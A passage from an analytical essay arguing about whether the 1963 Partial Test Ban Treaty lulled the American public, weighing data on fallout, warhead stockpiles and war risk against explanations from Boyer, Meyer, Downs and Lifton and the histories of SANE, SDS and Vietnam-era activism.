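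Moving tests underground limited the size of the explosions. The atmospheric tests averaged about 800 kilotons each, and the underground ones about 50. Boyer mentions underground tests of weapons fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but a country could no longer try out anything like the 50-megaton bomb of 1961. The limit mattered less than it might have, because by the mid-1960s American designers mostly wanted warheads small enough to fit several on one missile, and they could test those underground.

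### The arsenals

The world's nuclear arsenal grew after the treaty, but the American stockpile grew only briefly. It rose from 28,133 warheads in 1963 to its all-time peak of 31,255 in 1967, then fell to 25,830 by 1971. It climbed back to 28,537 in 1974, slightly above the 1963 level, and then declined again. In 1980 the United States had 14 percent fewer warheads than in 1963.

The Soviet arsenal grew far more than the American one shrank. By the usual estimates, the two countries together had roughly 32,000 warheads in 1963, 38,000 in 1970 and 54,000 in 1980. The world total rose until 1986, when it passed 70,000, according to *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013). Kristensen and Norris calculate that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built about 97 percent of all warheads ever made, so Britain, France and China hardly affect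 these totals.

A total is also a poor measure of what the weapons could do. The U.S. Department of Energy's count combines strategic warheads, meant for the enemy's homeland, with shorter-range ones meant for the battlefield, and it includes inactive warheads kept in depots. In the late 1960s and the 1970s the United States retired thousands of older weapons, many of them for air defense or battlefield use, while it added warheads to its long-range missiles.

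In 1970 the United States began to deploy MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. One program replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with 550 that carried three each, which raised the number of warheads from 550 to 1,650 without adding silos. Submarine missiles carried more, typically about ten. By the figures most often given, American strategic warheads increased from about 4,000 in 1970 to more than 9,000 in 1980, although the total stockpile shrank over the decade. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, and its strategic warheads increased from under 2,000 to 6,000 or more. A count of missiles would have missed most of this growth, and the 1972 strategic arms agreement limited missile launchers, not warheads.

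Boyer quotes two specialists who thought arms control had failed. Bernard Feld, an MIT physicist, wrote in 1975 that the test ban may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster." In 1976 the Swedish arms-control specialist Alva Myrdal made a wider complaint, writing that the superpowers' negotiations had "institutionalized" the competition and did not deserve the name of arms limitation. At a Stockholm peace institute, another researcher pointed out that in all the treaty-making of those years, neither side had given up a weapons system except to replace it with a more modern one.

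The fall in the American stockpile after 1967 is consistent with that last remark. More than 5,000 warheads left the stockpile in three years, but no treaty required this, and the military was preparing to deploy more capable weapons. Feld was plainly right about the ecology. "Disaster" goes too far if it means that the treaty itself made the arsenals larger. Both countries were developing new missiles before 1963, and without a treaty they could have tested the warheads above ground or below it. It is fairer to say that the treaty did almost nothing to slow either country down. If it made the arsenals larger at all, it did so indirectly, by weakening the pressure on governments or strengthening the military's claim to new programs.

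Americans in particular were in more danger from an attack in 1980 than in 1963. In 1963 the Soviet Union probably had no more than a few hundred weapons that could reach the United States, but by 1980 it had thousands. Fiske found that Americans had grown much more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, so the public seems to have understood the change quite well even while paying little attention.

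### The likelihood of war

The chance of a nuclear war can't be measured the way fallout in milk or the number of warheads can, but events suggest that it fell after 1963. In the two years before the treaty, the superpowers confronted each other over Berlin and then over Cuba. In the decade after it, they had no direct confrontation as dangerous as either. Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line for messages between the two governments, which their leaders had badly needed during the Cuban missile crisis. They backed opposite sides in Vietnam without fighting each other, and they went on to negotiate limits on their strategic weapons. According to a 1973 article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they had overcome, or would soon overcome, many of the obstacles to détente.

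Deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, is another reason to think war became less likely. In the early 1960s a surprise attack might have destroyed most of the Soviet Union's long-range weapons on the ground, so its government had a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before it lost them. As both sides put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, each could be more confident of striking back after an attack, so neither had to decide as quickly. On this view, some of the arms buildup made war less likely, and it was consistent for people to fear war less as the arsenals grew.

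The case against it starts with a crisis in October 1973, the same year as the IAEA's hopeful assessment. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel, the superpowers were supplying opposite sides, and Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers send forces to the region together and warned that the Soviet Union might act alone if the United States refused. The United States put its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces, on higher alert. The crisis passed within days, and neither government seems to have wanted a war. But it happened at the height of détente, which suggests that a local war could still draw in both superpowers despite their better relations.

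Accidents and false warnings also continued. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium. Another bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland two years later. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion. In November 1979 a training program simulating a Soviet attack somehow ended up on the live computers of the American warning system, and officers at several command posts saw what looked like a massive launch. They checked satellite and radar data, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980.

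Some people read these incidents as near misses, others as proof that the precautions worked. The precautions did work each time, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when no superpower crisis was under way, so the officers on duty had little reason to expect an attack. The same alarms would have been harder to dismiss during a crisis like that of October 1973. Because a false alarm is much more dangerous when relations are bad, the thaw probably did reduce the risk from accidents, though it did not make them rarer.

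Two developments after the treaty raised the risk. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The Federation of American Scientists said this posed no immediate threat to the United States, since China would need many years to build a significant arsenal, but that every additional nuclear power increased the chance that someone would use the weapons and start a larger war. The second development was MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target, which weakened the logic of deterrence. When each missile has one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile to destroy one of the enemy's, and gains nothing by the exchange. With three accurate warheads per missile, the attacker might destroy two or three silos for each missile it uses. Each side then has more to gain by firing first and more to fear from waiting. Submarines limited this problem but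 did not remove it, since nobody could find and destroy all of them at once.

The absence of nuclear war between 1964 and 1980 is very weak evidence that the risk had halved, because war was unlikely either way. With a 1 percent chance of war every year, the chance of getting through those 17 years without one would have been 84 percent. With half that yearly chance, it would have been 92 percent. Even with a yearly chance of 5 percent, which is alarmingly high, the world would have avoided war about two times in five.

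The risk of war probably fell from its level in 1961 and 1962 and stayed lower through most of the following decade, with a spike in 1973. Part of that fall came before the treaty, as the Cuban crisis ended and both leaders drew back from confrontation. The share of Americans who expected a world war soon also dropped by more than half before the treaty, then rose somewhat by 1965. Nobody knows how far the real risk fell. By the end of the 1970s relations were getting worse, and the case that the risk was still lower than in the early 1960s was much weaker.

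### When a less likely war is still as dangerous

If war became less likely while the arsenals grew, the two changes had opposite effects on the danger. One way to combine them is to multiply the chance of a war in a given year by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected number of deaths per year. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of war is 2 percent a year and that a war would kill 100 million people. The expected toll is 2 million deaths a year. Now suppose that the chance of war halves to 1 percent while both sides double their arsenals. What happens to the expected toll depends on how many more people the larger arsenals would kill:

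| Deaths in a war after the arsenals double | Expected deaths per year | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.5 million | Lower |
| 200 million | 2 million | The same |
| 300 million | 3 million | Higher |

Because the chance of war has halved, the expected number of deaths stays the same only if a war would kill exactly twice as many people. The increase could easily be smaller, because planners would aim the first few hundred weapons at the most important targets, including the largest cities, and many later ones would fall on places already in ruins or on missile silos far from towns. Deaths could also more than double if the extra weapons drew in countries that a smaller war would have spared, or if the larger war caused crops to fail around the world.

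The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew by about 70 percent between 1963 and 1980. If the deaths a war would cause grew in proportion, the yearly chance of war would have had to fall by about two fifths to keep expected deaths from rising. Worldwide, deaths probably grew more slowly than the stockpile, since the 32,000 warheads of 1963 were already more than enough to destroy every large city in both countries. American deaths, though, could have grown much faster, because so few Soviet weapons could reach the United States in 1963. If an attack in 1980 would have killed three times as many Americans as one in 1963, the chance of an attack would have had to fall by two thirds to offset that.

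The chance of war depended partly on the arsenals, but the calculation treats the two as separate. If secure missiles made leaders more cautious, adding them made war less likely, which offset the greater damage a war would do. If MIRVs gave each side a reason to fire first, adding them made war both more likely and more destructive.

The third premise is therefore false for fallout, which had dropped by about four fifths by 1970, largely because the treaty held. The premise is true for the arsenals, which the treaty did not limit. By 1980 the world had far more warheads than in 1963, although the United States had fewer. The premise is uncertain for the likelihood of war. The risk probably fell for some years, so it was reasonable to worry less about war in 1965 than in 1962. But by the end of the 1960s hardly any Americans named nuclear war among the country's biggest problems. The danger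 would have had to almost disappear to justify such a complete loss of attention, and nothing in the record of those years suggests that it did.

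## How the treaty could have quieted the public

The danger from nuclear weapons did not fall far enough in the 1960s to explain why Americans stopped thinking about it. The argument's second premise is that the Partial Test Ban Treaty explains much of the change. Boyer does not single out the treaty. He gives five causes for the decline of concern and activism in the United States:

1. People thought the risk had fallen, because governments kept signing agreements.
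2. Nuclear weapons became harder to see and imagine.
3. Enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power offset the fear of bombs.
4. Nuclear strategy became more complicated and more reassuring.
5. The Vietnam War and the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s, drew activists away.

The treaty could have contributed directly to the first two items on the list. It could also have quieted the public by making governments look able to handle the problem, which the list does not give as a separate item.

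### Apparent progress

A treaty can make people think that governments are solving a problem even when they are not. Many people welcomed the test ban as a sign of such progress. The *New York Times* called it a "Major Step toward Easing Tension" in a banner headline, and I. F. Stone, a left-wing journalist who rarely trusted official announcements, wrote that "peace has broken out." In January 1964, Rabinowitch tried to explain the changed mood, listing the treaty alongside the easing of the Cuban conflict and some vague signs of better relations with the Soviet Union.

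After the test ban, several Latin American countries renounced nuclear weapons by treaty in 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile launchers. Jerome Spingarn, a former adviser to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained in 1974 that such diplomacy was "cosmetics." Samuel Day, who succeeded Rabinowitch as editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in 1975 that the "elaborate staging of arms control negotiations" had doubtless persuaded many people that the threat was shrinking.

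If apparent progress quieted the public, Americans should have become more confident after August 1963 that war was unlikely or that the arms race was ending. The polls show little sign of this, since expectations of a world war and of a continuing arms race both rose. Hope for a peaceful settlement with Russia did grow, but only later in 1964, after Rabinowitch had noticed the public had lost interest.

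Apparent progress is therefore a weak explanation for the behavior of ordinary Americans. It may better explain the behavior of editors and activists, who followed the negotiations closely and whose words Boyer mostly quotes. Spingarn and Day were also guessing at what other people thought. They wrote more than ten years after the test ban and knew about later agreements, so their remarks are more relevant to why the public stayed quiet in the 1970s than to why it went quiet in 1963.

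### Loss of visible harm

Open-air tests kept the arms race in the news because they produced pictures of mushroom clouds and, later, readings of strontium-90 in milk. Underground tests produced neither, so most Americans had no reason to notice that their country was still testing at a high rate. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that people scarcely thought about nuclear missiles because they "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled."

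Boyer argues that this loss of immediacy reinforced itself. Novels, films and television programs had both drawn on nuclear fear and spread it. Once the tests were out of sight, writers and producers turned to other subjects, and their audiences had fewer reminders of the danger. Television in particular relied on pictures, and an arms race conducted in laboratories and missile silos provided very few. Specialists' acronyms, such as FOBS and MARVs, and weapon names such as Minuteman and Hound Dog also made the danger feel less immediate.

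This explanation predicts that people would think about nuclear war less often without changing their minds about it, which is close to what the surveys found. It also predicts that protest would continue wherever fallout did. In the early 1970s, French tests in the Pacific provoked large protests in New Zealand and Australia, and both governments took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. Visible harm may also have helped the wider movement recover. In a talk published in Peace Magazine, Wittner lists radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants among the causes of the revival in the late 1970s.

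The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is harder to explain, because the campaign kept growing even though fallout decreased sharply. One reason may be that debris from earlier tests was still coming down, and newspapers were reporting strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. Another may be that governments could resume testing whenever they liked, so campaigners still had an urgent and specific demand.

After 1963, public attention also fell faster than the contamination. The Baby Tooth Survey in St. Louis found that children born in 1968 still had half as much strontium-90 as those born five years earlier. The survey ended in 1970, so local parents also lost a regular source of news about fallout. People seem to have relaxed when the explosions stopped and a treaty made new ones unlikely, without waiting for contamination in milk to fall, which was reasonable because it did fall.

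Some reminders of nuclear war disappeared for reasons other than the treaty. Memories of Hiroshima were fading, and the government had begun to play down civil defense. In 1961 President Kennedy had urged Americans on television to prepare shelters, and his administration had distributed 35 million copies of a booklet about them. Air-raid drills and sirens had reminded people of nuclear war itself, and the treaty did not require anyone to stop them.

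In 1970, two University of Missouri sociologists showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterward, which is some evidence that vividness matters. Boyer wonders how long the effect lasted, and compares it to drivers slowing down after they pass a bad accident and then speeding up again.

### Governments that seem able to cope

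David Meyer, who studies social movements at the University of California, Irvine, offers an explanation in *How to Save the World* that depends less on what people believe about the danger. He observes that experts usually argue about nuclear policy among themselves, and most are content with this as long as they expect to be heard. When one side keeps losing and stops trusting the usual channels, it appeals to the public. A new weapon or a newly discovered danger, such as fallout, makes people more willing to listen, and organizers unite very different groups behind a simple demand.

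The government then responds, perhaps by opening negotiations, softening its language or signing an agreement. Experts who had gone to the public can return to their committees. Moderate supporters see less need to give their time, and the simple demand that held the coalition together becomes less urgent. This can happen even if the government hasn't solved the problem, because, according to Meyer, mobilization declines when institutions "appear to demonstrate some elements of the capacity to manage" it. Winning a response therefore makes it harder for organizers to keep their supporters active.

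A person could think war was as likely in 1964 as in 1962 and still conclude that the government was working to prevent it and that another march would add little. Meyer's theory therefore fits the polls more easily than the idea that the treaty persuaded people they were safe. There is also some direct evidence for Meyer's theory among activists. Students for a Democratic Society, soon to be the leading New Left organization, cited the treaty in a 1963 manifesto as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid general nuclear war. By then the government also had permanent officials working on the problem at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, created in 1961.

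The theory also helps explain the revival. Meyer lists the failure of the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, among the political shifts that can set off protest, and describes how the Reagan administration announced that it intended to "prevail" in a nuclear conflict. People who had trusted officials to manage the arms race now had reason to doubt them. Meyer (1993), in *Protest Cycles and Political Process*, had already applied a similar approach to four waves of American protest against nuclear weapons, arguing that each depended on the political context as well as on activists' choices.

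But the moratorium is also a problem for this theory, because together with the Geneva talks it was a substantial response, and it did not shrink the movement. A signed treaty plausibly showed a capacity to manage the arms race that deadlocked talks did not, but the theory does not specify how much of a response is enough. If the only evidence that a government looked competent is that people stopped protesting, the explanation is circular. A fair test would need polls from before and after the treaty on whether people trusted their leaders to control the arms race. The nearest available figures, on the chances of a peaceful settlement with Russia, barely changed between August 1963 and March 1964.

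Movements can also shrink when institutions are plainly failing. The first wave of concern about the bomb, led by atomic scientists after 1945, faded within a few years without any agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Meyer attributes this to the Cold War, as fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. So a movement can decline without a treaty, though a treaty may be one cause of decline.

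### Interest that fades by itself

Perhaps the public would have lost interest by the mid-1960s whatever governments did. The economist Anthony Downs set out a general theory of this kind in a 1972 article, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. Downs thought that public concern about most major domestic problems moved through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
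2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention.
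5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals, while any agencies set up to deal with it carry on working.

Downs holds that boredom and discouragement are enough to end the public's intense interest in an issue. Meyer objects that theories of fatigue and inevitable cycles overlook what governments do in response to protest. Without a treaty, concern about nuclear weapons would have faded at about the same time if Downs is right, but would have lasted longer if Meyer is right, at least while the governments were visibly failing to agree.

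A few facts support Downs. Some of the drop in concern about international affairs came before the treaty, as the Cuban crisis receded. Wittner mentions activists who went back to private life, exhausted after a decade of campaigning. SANE was also losing members before the treaty, and in a short history of the organization, EBSCO says only that the treaty "accelerated the decline." But EBSCO attributes the earlier losses to how Cousins handled a charge of communist infiltration, which has little to do with boredom.

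Downs's theory has the most trouble explaining the timing. Alarm about fallout lasted for most of the period from 1954 to 1963, through several changes in the news, and then American writers and editors dropped the subject within months of the signing. The theory also applies most naturally to problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, because everyone else can forget about them, but fallout was in everybody's milk. A future nuclear war fits the theory better, since it threatens everyone but hurts nobody until it happens, so people have no daily suffering to remind them of it.

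Downs adds that the public tends to lose interest in a problem that has no "intrinsically exciting qualities" or has lost them. Nuclear testing lost most of its excitement when it moved underground. So even on this theory, the treaty could have hastened the decline by making the subject dull.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs never makes clear whether interest fades before or after the government acts. To track official activity, Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 changes to the structure of the US government between 1933 and 1982, including the creation, replacement and abolition of agencies. Activity in a policy area usually peaked when public concern did, or just afterward. This pattern fits Meyer's account, since the government usually responded before concern died away, but it fits Downs's equally well, since concern past its peak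 would fall even if the response had no effect.

The test ban came near the end of a period of intense concern, so some decline was likely anyway. American attention fell suddenly, which suggests that the events of 1963 sped up the decline, but the treaty was only one of those events. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than a year before, and relations between the superpowers were improving.

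### Reassurance from other sources

In September 1967 the US secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, explained the country's nuclear strategy to the public in a speech. He said the purpose of the weapons was deterrence, which rested on "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor." In principle, the arms race could end in a stable tie once each side was sure it could strike back.

The political scientist Roy Licklider wrote in 1971 that deterrence theory had taken much of the urgency out of disarmament, at least for a while. *Business Week* remarked in 1968 that living with the bomb "has turned out to be less frightening than it once seemed." But religious writers objected to a policy that depended on the threat to destroy whole societies, and McNamara himself warned in the same speech about the "mad momentum" of the arms race. Actual strategy was also less simple than the public version, since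 the military's war plan still gave priority to Soviet bases and missile sites.

A small group of civilian experts worked out this strategy at universities and research institutes such as the RAND Corporation, which had close ties to the Air Force. They used game theory and computer simulations, and much of their information was secret. Boyer compares the public's understanding of their debates to a medieval peasant's grasp of Thomas Aquinas. If he is right, the details probably comforted few people. Expert control more likely discouraged them from taking part. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau complained in the mid-1960s that citizens could not meaningfully debate nuclear strategy because they lacked the knowledge to judge it. People who felt unqualified to argue may have stayed at home even though they were just as worried as before.

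Civilian nuclear power offered a happier picture of the atom. Its chief promoter was Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who led the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s. He promised cheap electricity, medical wonders, abundant crops and power plants in "park-like settings," and his speech "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" didn't mention weapons. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought in 1967 that bright hopes for nuclear energy had become "an emotional counterweight" to the thought of nuclear destruction. Boyer agrees, but supports the idea with speeches and magazine articles. Surveys showing that people who liked nuclear power worried less about bombs would be better evidence.

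Most of this reassurance came too late to have started the decline. McNamara and Seaborg gave their speeches in 1967, and nuclear power grew quickly only from the middle of the decade, reaching 37 working plants by 1973. But Rabinowitch had already noticed the change of mood by the first days of 1964. Earlier promotion of nuclear energy had not prevented protest either. President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace program in 1953, and the first American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, just as SANE was forming. Deterrence theory and nuclear power probably helped keep the public calm later. Of Boyer's first four causes, only the apparent fall in risk and the loss of visible reminders were clearly at work in the autumn of 1963, and the treaty contributed to both.

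### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed that people stop responding to nuclear danger because it is too terrible to feel. He interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the early 1960s and found that many had shut down their emotions to carry on among the dead and dying. He called this psychic numbing, which *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) defines as "the inability or disinclination to feel."

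In an article in 1964 and a book in 1968, Lifton extended the idea to people who only faced the possibility of nuclear war. He argued that most of us cope with the thought of our own deaths by expecting something to outlast us, such as our children, our work or the natural world. A nuclear war could destroy all of these. People who cannot bear that thought deaden their feelings about it and carry on as usual, though they still know the danger. In an interview in Columbia University's *Talking with Dr. Lifton*, he said that Americans' awareness of what the hydrogen bomb could do "simply became outside of awareness."

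Boyer finds this suggestive but objects that it is "not time-specific." Nuclear weapons could have ended civilization both in 1961, when women in 60 cities went on strike, and in 1971, when hardly anybody protested. If the threat was numbing in both years, numbing alone cannot explain why protest declined. He makes the same objection to blaming public apathy on the Pentagon and its contractors, which were also rich and influential during the years of protest.

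A constant tendency such as numbing can still help explain a change if something else varies. In a 2022 conversation with Carroll about why nuclear fear comes and goes, Lifton said that authorities often encourage numbing, while protest movements help people break out of it. Boyer similarly treats numbing as a tendency that culture strengthens in some periods and resists in others. The end of open-air testing would then explain when people stopped paying attention, and numbing would explain why they stopped so readily.

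Ordinary forgetfulness could explain that too. People seldom think about things they aren't reminded of, frightening or not. Showing that Americans were numbed would require evidence that they were avoiding the subject, and there is some evidence that they weren't. In 1966, about a quarter had discussed nuclear war in the previous two weeks. Most Americans had also never been through anything like Hiroshima, so the survivors' reactions may not be a good guide to theirs.

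### Supporters who were satisfied and supporters who were lulled

The lulling effect is the claim that an agreement makes people relax more than the fall in danger warrants. It would apply to a student who joined the campaign to end the arms race and left because he wrongly thought the treaty had nearly ended it. It would not apply to a mother who joined in 1961 to get strontium-90 out of her children's milk and stopped going to meetings when the tests stopped, because she had got what she wanted. Nor would it apply to a member who was as worried as ever but was worn out, or who now spent every evening organizing against the war in Vietnam.

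Histories of the movement describe some supporters who were satisfied with what it had achieved and others who mistakenly believed the danger was over. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements* attributes the movement's fading after 1963 largely to its "success" and says that many activists felt free to return to their private lives. In his Peace Magazine talk, Wittner says that the treaty and the thaw convinced many activists, like the general public, that the nuclear crisis was over. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives the number of supporters in each group.

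The strikers of 1961 called for "Pure Milk-Not Poison" and "No Tests East or West," according to the publisher's description, at Fulcrum, of a history of Women Strike for Peace. The treaty largely met the demand about milk but not the one about tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother* recalls that the women had asked for a comprehensive test ban, but they still celebrated what they got. Robinson includes a photograph of Dagmar Wilson and Coretta Scott King leading a march at the United Nations on November 1, 1963, the second anniversary of the strike. The march does not show that anyone was fooled, because people can celebrate a partial victory while knowing it is partial.

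Individual supporters also had mixed motives. Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science who supported a Harvard faculty petition about testing, told The Harvard Crimson that radiation was the less compelling of his two concerns. The Student Peace Union had about four thousand paying members at its height, and Student Activism's *the campus antiwar movement that came before vietnam* (2013) reports that it lost focus after the signing as many members put their energy elsewhere. Students who moved straight into other campaigns were still willing to protest, and they did not necessarily think the nuclear problem was solved.

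The polls make it unlikely that the treaty lulled much of the general public. It is more plausible that it lulled activists, but the only evidence is recollections and a few contemporary comments.

The treaty gave people a reason to leave whether they were satisfied or mistaken, so the second premise holds in either case. Which of the two they were does matter when judging the treaty. Nobody misled the mother who wanted clean milk, and she owed the movement nothing more. But her departure still made things harder for the people who had hoped to end the arms race, because SANE and similar groups had relied on fallout to attract supporters who would not have joined for disarmament alone.

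Such a movement was almost bound to lose many of those supporters once fallout declined, unless it had first persuaded them to care about the weapons themselves. SANE had tried to do that from the start. After 1963 it also had trouble replacing the people who left. Underground tests in Nevada did not contaminate families' food, so appeals to stop them had to rest on more abstract arguments about the arms race.

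The British movement's decline suggests that a broader goal would have helped only to a limited extent. CND wanted Britain to disarm, so the treaty fell far short of its goal. If the movement had declined mainly because fallout was no longer an issue, CND should have held up much better than the American groups. It did outlast the Student Peace Union, but it too was declining by the mid-1960s.

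## Vietnam, the New Left and splits within the movement

The main objection to the argument's second premise is that the movement had other reasons to decline. American activists had been quarreling among themselves since 1960. The civil rights movement, and then the Vietnam War, gave them causes that seemed more urgent than a nuclear war that might never happen. In Britain the movement was in trouble two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and in Japan it split over which countries' bombs to condemn. If these problems would have ended the campaign anyway, the treaty only coincided with its decline.

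### SANE's purge

In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut charged that communists had infiltrated SANE. Norman Cousins privately assured Dodd that SANE would rid itself of any taint of disloyalty. The national board then barred communists from membership and revoked the charter of the Greater New York committee, a major target of Dodd's charges. The board also announced that SANE was a "deliberately autocratic organization" that could keep a close watch on its members.

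Linus Pauling and the veteran pacifist A. J. Muste were among the directors who resigned in the upheaval, according to Boyer, and the student branch broke away. SANE had never given its students much independence. One SANE leader later admitted that on arms control "we weren't looking for help from the youthful polloi."

The purge hurt SANE, but the wider movement kept growing. Student Activism reports that many of the students moved to the Student Peace Union. It had about 100 members in the spring of 1959, 1,500 by December 1961 and 3,500 a year later, according to the historical note in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Student Peace Union Records*. New groups independent of SANE appeared at Harvard, Berkeley and Wisconsin. In February 1962 the Harvard group, Tocsin, led a coalition that brought 5,000 students to Washington to protest against testing. Some lobbied Congress, a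 few met President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Kennedy sent coffee to the demonstrators outside in the snow.

The split came just before the movement's fastest growth, so it cannot by itself explain the decline three years later, but it may have had slower effects. The young people who might have been running SANE by 1965 had their own organizations, and when those organizations turned to other issues, SANE probably had few students left to continue its work.

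The Student Peace Union was also divided. Its *SPU Bulletin* (April 1963) printed a letter from a reader in Milwaukee who objected to an article attacking Dagmar Wilson of Women Strike for Peace for her testimony to the House Un-American Activities Committee. The reader feared that the students were about to start hunting for communists, as SANE had. Meanwhile, two socialist factions inside the group were fighting over whether to work within the Democratic Party. According to the Swarthmore note, this fight and the loss of the testing issue were among the reasons the group dissolved in the spring of 1964. A few members revived it on a smaller scale that fall, and it lasted until 1967.

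Student peace groups had faded on some campuses even before the treaty, but not on all. In the spring of 1963, a student at Oberlin College wrote that the Student Peace Union there had "degenerated into an arms control discussion group." Students for a Democratic Society published that report in its bulletin, and the same issue described a very active peace committee at the University of Michigan (SDS, 1963).

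### What the New Left thought about the bomb

The founders of SDS wrote in 1962 that "we may be the last generation in the experiment with living," but they did little about nuclear weapons. Boyer thinks this was partly a reaction against SANE. SDS admitted communists, let its chapters run themselves and distrusted SANE's reliance on famous names and access to politicians. It admired the civil rights movement, whose sit-ins looked more effective than SANE's newspaper advertisements. In 1963 and 1964, it used a grant from the auto workers' union to send organizers into poor neighborhoods, where they found that people cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

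Boyer adds that SDS's theory of American power made the bomb seem less urgent. SDS believed that skilled managers ran the United States on behalf of the corporations and were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war. It expected them to fight smaller wars against revolutions in poor countries instead, so it thought radicals should focus on opposing those wars. Boyer relies mainly on SDS's *America and the New Era* (1963), a manifesto that attributes to the Kennedy administration "a deep desire to avoid general nuclear war" and cites as a sign of this that it "has accepted a test ban."

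If SDS drew this conclusion from the treaty, then the treaty and the rise of the New Left are compatible explanations, because the treaty would have helped free activists for other work. But Boyer dates the manifesto to the weeks after the treaty's announcement in late July, which is probably too late. SDS prepared it at a convention on June 14–17, and one passage dates the writing to six weeks after that spring's civil rights protests in Birmingham, Alabama. Unless SDS revised the text later, the words about a test ban must refer to Kennedy's negotiating position, and perhaps to his American University speech of June 10.

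SDS did not think the danger was over, either. Its manifesto called a foreign policy aimed at disarmament "the first need" and warned that wars against revolutions carried "a continuing danger of escalation to full scale war." It also credited fear of nuclear war and fallout with drawing middle-class Americans out of their apathy. Boyer is right that SDS believed officials wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but SDS did not trust them to succeed.

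The most direct testimony that the treaty quieted activists comes from Todd Gitlin, who had helped lead the 1962 student protest in Washington and was now president of SDS. In a report that SDS (1963) published in December, less than three months after the Senate vote, Gitlin wrote that the test ban and the growth of the civil rights movement seemed "virtually to have halted" the campus peace demonstrations of recent years. He added that the old peace issues no longer played a significant part in what SDS discussed or did.

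Gitlin did not say how much each of the two causes mattered, and they came too close together for their timing to show it. The Birmingham protests took place in the spring of 1963, and the March on Washington on August 28, between the signing of the treaty and the Senate vote. The two causes may also have combined, since a student torn between campaigning against the bomb and against segregation in 1962 had an easier choice once the tests had stopped.

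As the decade went on, nuclear weapons mattered even less to the New Left. The writer Theodore Roszak, who had come out of the earlier peace movement, treated the bomb as "the prime symptom" of a diseased society, which gave readers no particular reason to campaign against the bomb itself. In 1969 a Maoist party in effect took over the national SDS. One of the party's leaders had welcomed China's first nuclear test as "a freedom bomb." The physicist I. I. Rabi, who tried to interest students in the arms race in the late 1960s, complained that they "kept spouting that society was corrupt." These attitudes help explain why the issue did not return to the campuses, but most of them developed after it had disappeared.

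### Vietnam

The Vietnam War drew the attention of people who opposed war because it was killing thousands, and young American men could be drafted to fight in it. Roy Licklider wrote in 1971 that many people had turned from nuclear policy to Vietnam, and that this had removed much of the public pressure on the government to change its nuclear policies. In 1967, David Inglis, a physicist and disarmament campaigner, had called the preoccupation with Vietnam the most tragic feature of the war from the long-range view of the nuclear age.

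SANE's records show that some of its leaders were reluctant to shift their focus from disarmament to Vietnam. Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote in June 1966 that SANE would much rather work on disarmament, then asked, "But is there any choice?" He thought major progress on anything else was unrealistic until the war ended. The board took the same view in July and made Vietnam SANE's top priority.

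The war then split the leadership. Benjamin Spock and others tied SANE to the most militant part of the antiwar movement, and the dispute became public at a conference of radical groups in Chicago in September 1967. Keys and Cousins resigned. Keys blamed the New Left, which in his view rejected democratic methods and offered "only protest and opposition." Spock left soon afterward, so SANE lost people from both sides. Inglis became president of a short-lived splinter group, the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, which tried to do the nuclear work that SANE had neglected.

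Boyer presents SANE's removal of "Nuclear" from its name in 1969 as a sign of how far the group had moved from its original purpose. *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)* (Paradowski, 2022) says that the group adopted its full name, including "Nuclear," that year. This is probably a mistake, because SANE had used that name since 1957. Paradowski also reports that SANE returned to the issue of nuclear weapons in 1969 with a campaign against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). If so, the name change is poor evidence that the group had abandoned the issue.

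Paradowski also connects SANE's troubles over Vietnam to the treaty, since SANE took up the war partly to find new members and money. In this account, some of the harm Vietnam did to SANE was an indirect effect of the treaty. Keys explained that the war left SANE no choice. But SANE could have been both sincere and short of funds, and the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* also attributes its loss of momentum to both the treaty and the war.

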